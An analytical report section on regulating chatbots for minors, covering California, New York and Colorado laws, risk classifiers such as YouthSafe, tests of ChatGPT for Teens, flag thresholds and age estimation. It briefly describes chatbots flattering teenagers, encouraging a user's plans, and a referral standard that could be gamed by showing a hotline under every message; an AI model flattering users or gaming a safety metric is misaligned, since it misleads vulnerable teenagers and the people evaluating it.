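California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, closely modelled on the British one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued, arguing that the act violated the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. A federal judge blocked the whole act in September 2023, before it took effect.

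In August 2024 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the part of that order covering impact assessments. The act required companies to report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, and the court reasoned that this forced them to express opinions about controversial speech and, in effect, to act as censors for the state. It set aside the rest of the order because the lower court had not analysed the other provisions closely enough. The judge blocked the whole act again in March 2025. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed that second order but kept the block on provisions it found too vague, such as the ban on using children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to them. All of these rulings were preliminary, so none settles whether the act is constitutional.

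British regulators can use an open-ended phrase such as "best interests" and explain it in guidance. An American legislature that does the same risks losing in court, because a company facing penalties must be able to tell what the law forbids. This may be one reason the chatbot laws of 2026 contain so many specific lists.

It is unclear how far the free speech argument applies to chatbots. A feed mostly carries what other people wrote, whereas a chatbot company's own system produces the words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death, declined at that early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, though other courts may disagree.

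### The EU and Australia

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the EU's Digital Services Act. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission recommends private accounts by default, switching off features that encourage excessive use, such as streaks and autoplay, and relying less on behavioural tracking when recommending content. It also recommends safeguards for chatbots built into platforms, so that minors aren't pushed towards them. The guidelines apply to online platforms, which EU law defines as services that spread users' content to the public. A chatbot in its own app doesn't fit that definition well, so the guidelines would cover it less clearly than the same chatbot inside a social network.

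Australia amended its Privacy Act in December 2024 to require a Children's Online Privacy Code and gave its Information Commissioner until 10 December 2026 to register one. The code's legal scope is much wider than social media and probably includes chatbots.

### Three chatbot laws

American states have moved faster on chatbots than on general design codes. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve of the new laws. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, and ten add duties toward minors. California, New York and Colorado pursue the same aim in different ways.

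The table draws on the text of California's law reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the printed bill in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

| | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B | Colorado, HB 26-1263 |
|---|---|---|---|
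| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027, most duties 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties start 1 January 2027 |
| Age | Determine every user's age or protect everyone | Withhold banned features unless an approved method shows the user is an adult | Estimate age by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods |
| Defaults | Memory and push notifications off; one hour per session, two hours a day | Twelve banned features | No points or rewards that encourage use; privacy tools for minors or parents |
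| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on, with an exception for safety | No use of personal or health information from over 12 hours ago or from an earlier session | No general ban |
| Crisis response | Refer to crisis services; in an imminent case, alert a linked parent or offer a direct route to a helpline | Nothing new, but an earlier state law requires referral | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
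| Outside checks | Independent audit by 2029, then every two years | None | None, but an annual report to the attorney general |

California's law, also called Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. It is the closest of the three to a design code. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, publish a child safety policy, and test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. They can either determine users' ages or protect everyone, which is almost the same choice that the UK code's third standard gives.

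*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that an operator that keeps children out altogether needs only to meet the age requirement and publish a description of how it does so. That gives companies a reason to exclude teenagers instead of designing for them, the opposite of the British code's purpose. A large company with many young users will probably still find compliance worthwhile, but a small one may not.

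The law gives some weight to evolving capacities. Parents must be able to cut off a child under 16 entirely, but the law does not require this for 16- and 17-year-olds. It also lets companies store older teenagers' past conversations if they don't build lasting profiles from them. But only a parent can change the main defaults, which stay fixed if no parent has linked an account. A 17-year-old whose parents are absent or hostile therefore has less control than one whose parents are helpful.

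New York treats a 17-year-old the same as a seven-year-old and gives parents no way to unlock a banned feature. Colorado leaves more to minors, since the summary of its enacted law says that privacy tools go to the minor or a parent. The House's April version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), would have let minors decide whether a chatbot uses past sessions to personalise its answers, though the Senate later amended the bill.

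### Three answers to what a chatbot may remember

The three states differ most on memory, and the difference matters in Sam's case. Suppose that on a Thursday Sam types the lines about not wanting to be here, then comes back on Monday with homework.

New York's bill appears to bar the chatbot from using Thursday's conversation at all, because it came from an earlier session and concerned Sam's mental health. The bill also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, so a follow-up question to Sam on Monday would apparently break both rules. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry context about danger from one conversation into later ones, also look unlawful for New York minors, because the relevant clause has no safety exception.

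The ban covers use by the chatbot during an interaction, so a company could perhaps still let a separate system or a human reviewer look at earlier conversations. Governor Kathy Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), but the printed bill restricts use and does not mention storage.

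In California, the general memory is off by default, but the definition of memory leaves out information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". The chatbot might therefore remember Sam's bleak night even though it forgets details like the name of Sam's dog. That helps if Sam is still in danger, but the exception has no time limit, and the information it covers is the kind most likely to mislead once Sam has recovered. If the company alerts Sam's parents, it must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

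Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's law, like those of Georgia and Oregon, requires escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. This pushes companies to keep some record of earlier signs, because they can't recognise a repeated one otherwise.

None of these rules closely follows the evidence on persistence. Twelve hours is too short, because a teenager who was suicidal on Thursday is still at higher risk on Monday. An open-ended exception is too long for a single bad night. New York's rule has a good rationale, since remembered confidences make a chatbot feel like a friend. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet in support of the bill, lists user data among the means chatbots use to simulate companionship. But the legislature could have banned remembered confidences in ordinary conversation and allowed a narrow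 safety use for a few weeks.

### Who checks compliance

California requires the strongest outside check, an independent audit, but the first isn't due until 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that date. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor's full report stays confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary.

Colorado does not require an audit, but its reports could prove more useful to outsiders. Companies must start reporting to the state on 1 July 2027, and the state must publish information from the reports, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The House version would have required companies to report their number of crisis referrals each year. That count would have the same weakness as OpenAI's figure for police referrals. If the state also asked for error rates, it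 would get data that no company now publishes.

New York relies on penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and its attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

### Critics and supporters

The most detailed criticism comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* argues that legislators are reusing a failed approach from social media. ITIF says that age checks for all users make adults hand over personal information, and that the less intrusive methods make mistakes. It also warns that vague duties to prevent harm could lead companies to block useful material about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. It objects to time limits because they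 treat every family alike, though a habit that harms one child may be valuable for another.

ITIF would prefer parents to have good controls and a setting on each device that marks its user as a child. Apps would check for that signal, and nobody else would have to prove their age. California's system is similar. Eichen and Leong explain that under a separate California law, phones and other devices will collect the user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps. The main difference is that ITIF's setting is optional. ITIF's objection has more force for chatbots used in a web browser, where the device signal may be missing and companies will probably need face scans, identity documents or similar methods.

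ITIF also supports requiring referral to crisis services, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. They mostly disagree about who should bear the burden of protecting minors.

*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a Business Council of New York State memo on an earlier version of the bill, warned that it would effectively ban minors from tools they increasingly need. That is an overstatement, because the law bans features, not access. But New York's definition covers almost any general chatbot, and a company that can't guarantee its model will never flatter a teenager or offer an opinion may decide that refusing teenagers is safer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. A court blocked parts of California's design code for vagueness, and a court could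 well find the same fault here.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks Colorado to wait at least twelve months after issuing the final rules before enforcing them. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The request is fair because companies may get the final rules only weeks before they apply.

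Supporters reply that companies had years to act voluntarily and that children died in the meantime. Hochul read a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, about his plans to kill himself. Common Sense Media called the New York bill a huge victory and a model for other states, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Some campaigners think the laws are too weak. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that parents objected to phrases such as "technically feasible" and "reasonable measures" because they leave companies so much discretion.

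The strongest argument on this side comes from JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission. It concludes that voluntary commitments did little to reduce harm from social media, and that a lack of public data delayed intervention. It acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that particular chatbot features cause harm across the population. It recommends legislating against the most extreme harms now, requiring companies to disclose more, and reviewing the laws once there is evidence. I find this more persuasive than waiting, mainly because outsiders can't produce the evidence while companies hold the data. This reasoning supports audits and published error rates better than it supports New York's list of banned features.

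ITIF and JCOTS also disagree about whether to regulate companion apps separately from general chatbots. ITIF thinks regulating them together burdens products that pose little risk of emotional dependence. JCOTS finds the distinction meaningless for policy because people also use general chatbots for companionship. Sam's bleak night happened in an app Sam mainly uses for homework, which supports JCOTS's view.

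### What carries over from feeds to conversation

Rules on default settings probably transfer best to chatbots. Notifications, session limits and targeted advertising work much the same in a chatbot as in a feed, and an inspector can check their default settings in minutes. The Snap case suggests that the duty to assess risks before launch also transfers.

Rules about what a chatbot may say are harder to enforce than rules about features such as autoplay, which is either on or off. A chatbot that usually avoids flattering teenagers will sometimes do it anyway. To check compliance, an auditor would have to run many conversations, decide what counts as flattery, and set a tolerable failure rate. The three laws leave most of that open, although California and Colorado require only reasonable or feasible measures.

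Time limits can carry over from video feeds to chatbots, but interrupting a conversation is riskier than interrupting scrolling because the teenager may be explaining why they want to die. California's one-hour limit has no stated exception for this, so companies will need to make sure that the crisis referral still appears.

Profiling is the biggest difference between feeds and chatbots. On a feed, a profile mainly serves the company, so a child loses little when it is switched off. In a chatbot, the same record of past conversations can deepen a teenager's attachment, reveal a growing danger, or preserve a false impression of them. A rule that only requires less data will reduce all three effects. It would be better to set separate limits for each use, with shorter time limits for those that depend on a temporary state.

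The British code also gives children a way to challenge what a company has recorded about them, which the three American laws mostly leave out. Its fifteenth standard requires easy tools for exercising data rights, including the right to have mistakes corrected. California's general privacy law has a right of correction too, but Adam's Law does not apply it specifically to flags. A right of correction may still not be enough for Sam. If the flag from the bleak night was right when the system made it, the company could reasonably reply that there is nothing to correct, even if the flag no longer describes Sam at all.

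## How well classifiers detect risk in what young people write

The value of a company's response to a flag depends on whether the flag was right. The risk classifier scored two texts from Sam, a revenge story and a few lines about not wanting to be here. Classifiers tend to get both kinds of writing wrong. The story was probably fiction but looked like a threat, while the lines could pass for an ordinary complaint but may have been a real disclosure.

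### Why teenagers' messages are hard to classify

Teenagers often exaggerate by talking about death. "I'm dead" usually means that something was funny, and "kms", short for "kill myself", often expresses ordinary stress, such as over a maths test. Occasionally the writer means it literally. The words are the same either way, so a classifier has to rely on the surrounding text, which a homework chat may not provide. Slang also changes quickly, so a classifier trained on last year's messages will probably become less accurate even if teenagers' wellbeing hasn't changed.

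Dark humour causes a similar problem, because someone can mention something true as a joke and still be able to take it back. The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes a tester who told ChatGPT about symptoms of psychosis and then wrote that it had all been a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. A teenager retracting a true disclosure could type exactly the same message as one clearing up a misunderstanding.

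Fiction mostly produces false positives. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier specifically on young people's chats. It flagged a role-play as violent because the chatbot, playing the film killer Michael Myers, talked about its "victims" while the young user joked along.

Quoted text is also hard for classifiers to judge. A teenager may paste in song lyrics, a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*, or a frightening message a friend has just sent. With the friend's message, someone may be in danger, but an alert about the account holder would go to the wrong parents.

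Some disclosures are easy to overlook. YouthSafe missed an exchange in which a young person mentioned, almost in passing, that bullies used to call them annoying and tell them to shut up. It's debatable whether such a remark needs a response, but a good listener would probably notice it.

Risk may also become apparent only over a long conversation. In a statement quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, OpenAI acknowledged that some chats "may start out benign or exploratory" and then shift. A classifier that scores each message separately can miss the shift, because no message is much worse than the one before it.

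OpenAI says less than 2% of teens chat for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But even 1% would be 10,000 in every million, and teenagers who talk to a chatbot for that long are probably more likely than most to be lonely or unwell.

### YouthSafe and its dataset

Yu and colleagues built a dataset called Youth AI Risk (YAIR) to train and test YouthSafe. They recruited 15 young Americans, 11 of them aged 13 to 17 and the others 18 to 21, who exported their chats from services such as ChatGPT and Character.ai and chose which ones to share. They cut 344 conversations into 3,999 snippets, each with one message and one reply, and labelled every snippet for risk. When the researchers labelled the first 15% separately, they agreed closely (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

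Only 918 of these real snippets, about 23%, contained any risk, and many kinds of risk were missing entirely. The researchers therefore used language models to generate more snippets. One model invented scenarios, specifying the young person's age and background, the chatbot's persona and the situation, and another wrote the dialogues. Three models then voted on whether each snippet showed the intended risk, and their verdicts mostly matched those of human experts on a sample of 1,720. This added 8,450 snippets, for a total of 12,449 covering 78 types of risk, including grooming and emotional over-reliance.

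Many of YAIR's risk labels concern the chatbot's conduct, such as flirting with a user or giving bad advice, so a risky snippet doesn't necessarily mean a young person is at risk. In one snippet, the user hopes to marry a girl and the chatbot cheerfully encourages it, which the researchers labelled as undue influence. The scores below therefore measure how well each model spots risky conversations, which is a broader task than finding teenagers in danger.

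The test used 2,921 snippets that Yu and colleagues held back from training, 1,852 of them risky. The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures.

| Model | Risky snippets caught | Flags that were right | Harmless snippets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 91% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8% | 92% | 1% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 23% | 70% | 17% |
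| WildGuard | 44% | 89% | 10% |
| Aegis | 66% | 84% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 88% | 21% |

The existing models' F1 scores, which combine the first two columns, ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's tool to 0.74 for Aegis, and YouthSafe scored 0.88. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Aegis were given YAIR's own risk definitions, which improved the performance of WildGuard and Aegis a good deal.

The comparison with Aegis is the most informative, because Yu and colleagues made YouthSafe by training Aegis further. The two wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless snippets, but YouthSafe missed 11% of the risky ones, compared with 34% for Aegis. OpenAI's and Meta's tools wrongly flagged almost no harmless snippets but missed more than nine in ten risky ones, probably because they were designed to find blatant abuse. The OpenAI tool, the Moderation API, is offered to outside developers, so its score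 is not a good guide to how well ChatGPT's own monitoring works.

YouthSafe would probably do worse in real use. Language models wrote 73% of the test snippets, by the same process that produced much of the training data, which gave YouthSafe an advantage over the other classifiers. And 63% of the test snippets were risky, far more than in real chats. If the share were 23%, as in the volunteers' own logs, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 56% of YouthSafe's flags would be right. The share of correct flags would be lower still among all teenagers if the company were looking for something as rare as a planned attack.

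YouthSafe was also better at detecting risk than at identifying its type. In the category covering self-harm, grooming and mental health, it missed only 12% of risky snippets but assigned just 59% of them to the right category. A company needs the category to choose a response, since a teenager who is being groomed needs different help from one who is suicidal.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring one snippet at a time can miss risks that build up over several turns. They also gave every type of risk equal weight, although encouraging self-harm is worse than repeating a stereotype.

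### How few safeguards anyone has tested

YouthSafe is unusual because its makers both built and tested it. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI published between 2019 and 2026, selected from 750 search results. For each safeguard in those studies, they recorded whether researchers had only proposed it, built it, or also evaluated it. For most risks they found only proposals. Researchers had built few of the safeguards and evaluated fewer still, and the evaluations often measured technical performance without checking whether young people were safer.

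Two of the three reviewers also worked on YouthSafe, so they had some interest in finding a gap. They searched eight venues in human-computer interaction, responsible AI, and security and privacy, and 71 of the 100 studies came from a single conference. The search did not cover medical journals or companies' private tests, so the review is good evidence of what academic computer scientists have published but weaker evidence of all the work that exists.

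YouthSafe's 89% is also a technical score, so it doesn't show whether flagging protects teenagers. To show that, researchers would have to find out whether flagged teenagers got help and then did better than similar teenagers who weren't flagged. This is hard to arrange because researchers can't ethically ignore suicidal messages to create a comparison group. They could instead compare different responses to a flag, or compare teenagers on either side of the threshold for flagging.

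### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested a deployed product, ChatGPT, between 13 July and 17 August 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, and the testers repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September, for more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource. The testers sent these from accounts for a fictional 13-year-old with a linked parent.

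| Reply to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The Institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals, but ChatGPT had missed only about six fewer before the launch. The fall in hotline referrals was larger and very uneven. The rate fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

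ChatGPT also erred in the other direction, giving a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD when the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. The Institute worries that a teenager who keeps getting referrals for trivial things will stop reading them and miss one that matters.

The Institute expects a product to give a referral in at least 95% of warranted cases for the most severe harms. ChatGPT fell short of this on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. The standard measures only missed referrals, so a chatbot could meet it by showing a hotline number under every message. Capping unnecessary referrals as well would make it harder to game.

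The share of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question also fell, from virtually all before the launch to 13% afterwards. Asking a question, such as whether the teenager is safe right now, is one of the few ways a chatbot can check its first impression.

The two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, so some of the changes may have come from updates to the underlying model rather than from teen mode. The Institute also didn't measure how consistently its scorers agreed. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources on under-18s' screens during the period. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT showed more hotlines overall, for instance in conversations about drugs, but fewer to depressed teenagers. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the rates by topic.

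Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that the chatbots had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but couldn't safely handle the wider range of mental health conditions.

#### The missing parent alerts

In the tests where no parent alert arrived, the testers posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis, playing each one on new accounts for between five minutes and an hour.

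Four alerts did arrive elsewhere in the tests, two on each of two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. On the account from before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first crisis message and the other came three days after it. On the later account, each alert came within an hour of the testers raising the topic.

The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how alarming a conversation is. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that alerts don't work until about three hours after a parent and teen link their accounts. It said most of the testing may have finished before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Both explanations fit the four alerts, because the two older accounts had long histories and had been linked for a long time.

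The new accounts that had been linked for longer could show which of the two explanations is right. The Institute found that some of these still produced nothing more than three hours after linking, and Fowler (2026) says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testing team saw failures well beyond that window. This favours the Institute's explanation, though the Institute hasn't said how many such accounts there were. None of the tests covers an account like Sam's, with months of homework, a long-standing parental link and one bleak night.

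#### The failure to recognise teenagers

ChatGPT for Teens covers only users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle-school homework, puberty and locker combinations. They eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

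OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately waits for several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protections meanwhile. The seven-day test therefore can't rule out that the accounts would have switched later, but it does show that a 13-year-old who lies about their age at registration can spend a week outside teen mode.

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI, as ABC News points out, and it campaigned for New York's chatbot law, so it has incentives both to favour AI companies and to criticise them.

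### Why most flags are wrong when danger is rare

The Institute's testers knew which of their invented teenagers were in crisis, but a company doesn't know which of its users are. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 1,000,000 teenage users, and 100 of them pose a serious risk to themselves or others. The company's classifier flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged account and keep the flag on 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones.

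| | Teens who pose a serious risk | Other teens | Share who pose a serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 72 | 200 | 26% |

Suppose a classifier screens one million teenagers, 100 of whom are real cases. If it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, more than 99% of the teenagers it flags are harmless. Catching all 100 would raise the share of real cases among the flags only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting the false flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

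Human review helps a great deal, but nearly three quarters of the teenagers still flagged after it are harmless, and 28 of the 100 dangerous ones have been missed. The true share of dangerous teenagers among those flagged is probably lower than 26%, because that figure assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Both work from the same text, so a realistic revenge story could fool both for the same reason.

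A false flag rate of 1% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because it is the share of teenagers wrongly flagged, and each teenager sends many messages. If each sends 300 messages a month and the classifier scores every message separately, it can wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 30,000. In its test, YouthSafe wrongly flagged about one harmless snippet in five. A company could not use a classifier with that error rate to pick out individual teenagers, though it might use one to make the chatbot's replies a little more careful.

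The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how rare the problem is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If the same rate held for teenagers, there would be 1,500 cases among a million of them. With the same classifier and reviewers, about 12% of flags would then be real before review and 84% after it.

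Explicit signs of planning are much more common than suicide attempts, so a company could report either 26% or 84% for the same system, depending on what it counts as a real case. A published accuracy figure means little without that definition.

### When a flag justifies acting

Whether a flag that is 0.9% likely to be real justifies doing anything depends on what the company would do. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let B be the benefit of acting when it is real, and C the cost of acting when it isn't, each compared with doing nothing. On average, acting brings a gain of p × B and a loss of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

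p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms with p to the left gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If a justified action does four times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the company should act whenever p is above 20%. The thresholds below are illustrative because nobody has measured B or C for any of these actions.

| Action | Illustrative threshold | What it assumes | Classifier flag alone (0.9%) | After human review (26%) |
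|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | 0.5% | B is 199 times C | Act | Act |
| Tell a parent | 20% | B is 4 times C | Don't act | Act |
| Tell the police | 50% | B equals C | Don't act | Don't act |

A flag that is almost certainly false can still justify showing a teenager a helpline, because an unnecessary helpline takes up only a few seconds of their time. That flag is nowhere near enough to justify calling a parent. The classifier can therefore trigger the mildest responses on its own, but a person has to review the flag before anyone outside the conversation hears about it.

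A threshold somewhat below 50% for calling the police is reasonable, but one near 1% is hard to justify, even though a call could prevent a killing. B is the benefit of the call, which is less than the value of the life because a police visit doesn't always prevent an attack. C is also larger than it looks, because at a 1% threshold the police could receive up to 99 reports about harmless teenagers for every real one, and they would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

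B and C can change with circumstances. One of the Institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father. For a real teenager in that position, an alert might do harm even if the danger were real. B would then be negative, and no value of p would justify the alert. C also rises when a helpline is offered repeatedly, as the Institute suspected after seeing the replies about ADHD.

The rule also needs a value for p, which a classifier's score doesn't supply directly. A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% chance only if the company has checked that about 70% of past cases with that score turned out to be real. This check, called calibration, requires knowing how those cases ended. Companies rarely find out, especially when they took no action.

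Sometimes the best response to an uncertain p is to learn more. If the classifier gives Sam's bleak night a p of 5%, ChatGPT can show a helpline and also ask whether Sam is thinking about suicide. Sam's answer may raise p well above 20% or lower it almost to zero, though Sam may not answer honestly. Because flags lose weight over time, p would be much lower after a month of ordinary messages.

### Whether minors need separate thresholds

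Yu and colleagues argue against using one standard for all ages, partly because a model sensitive enough for teenagers could be oversensitive for adults. Under the rule, their proposal could mean that age changes p, the chance that a given message signals danger, or that it changes B and C, which set the threshold.

There is a strong case for estimating p separately for minors. A gory revenge fantasy about classmates is weaker evidence of danger when it comes from a 15-year-old who writes horror stories than from a 45-year-old who has never written fiction, and 15-year-olds write more stories. A company should therefore calibrate its scores separately for minors, using cases that involve minors. Otherwise a 20% threshold could unintentionally mean acting at an actual risk of 10% for teenagers and 30% for adults.

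It is less clear whether the thresholds should be lower or higher for minors. Yu and colleagues consider missed cases worse than false flags for young people, which would mean lower thresholds. That makes sense for a helpline, where B is far larger than C at any age. For contacting the police, C may well be larger for a minor, since a mistaken visit can affect how a teenager is treated at school for years, and the threshold should then be higher than for an adult. Telling a parent has no real equivalent for adults, so there is no adult threshold to adjust. Lowering every threshold for minors would therefore be right for the mild actions but possibly wrong for the severe ones.

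A company can apply separate thresholds only if it knows who is a minor, and the Institute's 19-year-old accounts suggest that it often won't. For actions that do little harm if unneeded, such as showing a helpline, it is simplest to use the same low threshold for everyone, which also protects a 13-year-old who registered as an adult. Separate thresholds make more sense for the few actions where age greatly changes the consequences of a mistake. The company has time to check the user's age before taking those actions, unless the danger is immediate.

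"Minor" is a broad category. The Institute compared accounts for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated them. If any threshold should vary within the teens, it is the one for telling a parent, which is probably more useful and less intrusive at 13 than at 17.

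## Estimating a user's age and the cost of getting it wrong

Special rules for minors protect only the minors a company recognises, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests showed that ChatGPT can fail to recognise a 13-year-old who registers as an adult. A company can also mistake an adult for a child, and the adult may then have to show their face or passport to correct the error. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band. Simple methods make many mistakes of both kinds, and more accurate ones require everyone to give up more privacy.

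### Five ways to establish an age

Australia tested more than 60 age assurance products from 48 vendors before restricting young people's access to social media. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* sorts them into three types. Verification checks documents, estimation uses physical features such as a face, and inference uses existing information. Companies also rely on the age users declare and, increasingly, on a signal from the phone or computer.

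| Method | What it uses | How it goes wrong | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The birth date a user types | A 13-year-old can type any year | Almost nothing |
| Document check | A passport, driving licence or similar | Borrowed documents; many young people have none | Giving an identity to a company or its contractor |
| Facial estimation | A selfie | Errors of two or three years are ordinary | A face image, though some products process it on the phone |
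| Operating-system signal | The age on record for the device | A false age at setup, shared devices, no signal in some browsers | An age bracket that apps can see |
| Behavioural prediction | What someone does on the service, and when | Adults can behave like teenagers, and teenagers like adults | Continuing analysis of their activity |

The reliability of the operating system's age signal depends on who set up the device. If a parent entered the true birth date, the signal is probably the best easily obtained evidence of the user's age, but if a 14-year-old set up the phone alone, it is still self-declaration.

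Companies can combine methods so that few people have to go through the intrusive ones. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which covers age estimation in the Australian trial, recommends a buffer zone around the legal age. For an 18+ service, a company might accept anyone whose face looks 21 or older, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for a document.

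### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI relies mainly on age prediction, which means inferring from account signals and behaviour whether a user is probably under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the version launched in January 2026 used the age of the account, the hours when the user was usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

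No single signal is strong evidence of a user's age. An account that is quiet during school hours, active at five in the afternoon and used for quadratic equations could be Sam's, but it could also belong to a maths tutor. The model has to combine the signals, and its estimate can override the birth date a user gave at registration. When OpenAI isn't confident, or has too little information, it gives the user the teen version.

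Predictions can also change. If a new one suggests that an adult account may belong to a minor, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens and sends the user an email and a prompt. The account keeps working, with the teen protections and without advertising. An adult can then verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI never receives them, but it gets a date of birth or an age prediction. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. Some accounts can't start a check, but an adult moved into the teen version by a new prediction always can.

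Age is unusual among the things a company guesses about a teenager because it changes at a known rate. If Sam's account moves from "under 18" to "adult" and back, either Sam's behaviour has changed or OpenAI has changed the model. In July, for example, Sam has no homework and may use the chatbot only to write a few stories after midnight. Teenagers' habits change faster than adults', so predictions of their age may well be less stable too, although OpenAI has not published how often its predictions change. One reliable fact, such as the date Sam turns 18, would let OpenAI classify the account correctly without analysing Sam's topics again.

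### What is known about its accuracy

OpenAI has published no error rates for its age-estimation system. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-18 users a week, that would be about 12 million young people. The figure dates from before OpenAI postponed its planned erotic mode in March 2026, and the company says it keeps refining the model, so the current rate may be lower.

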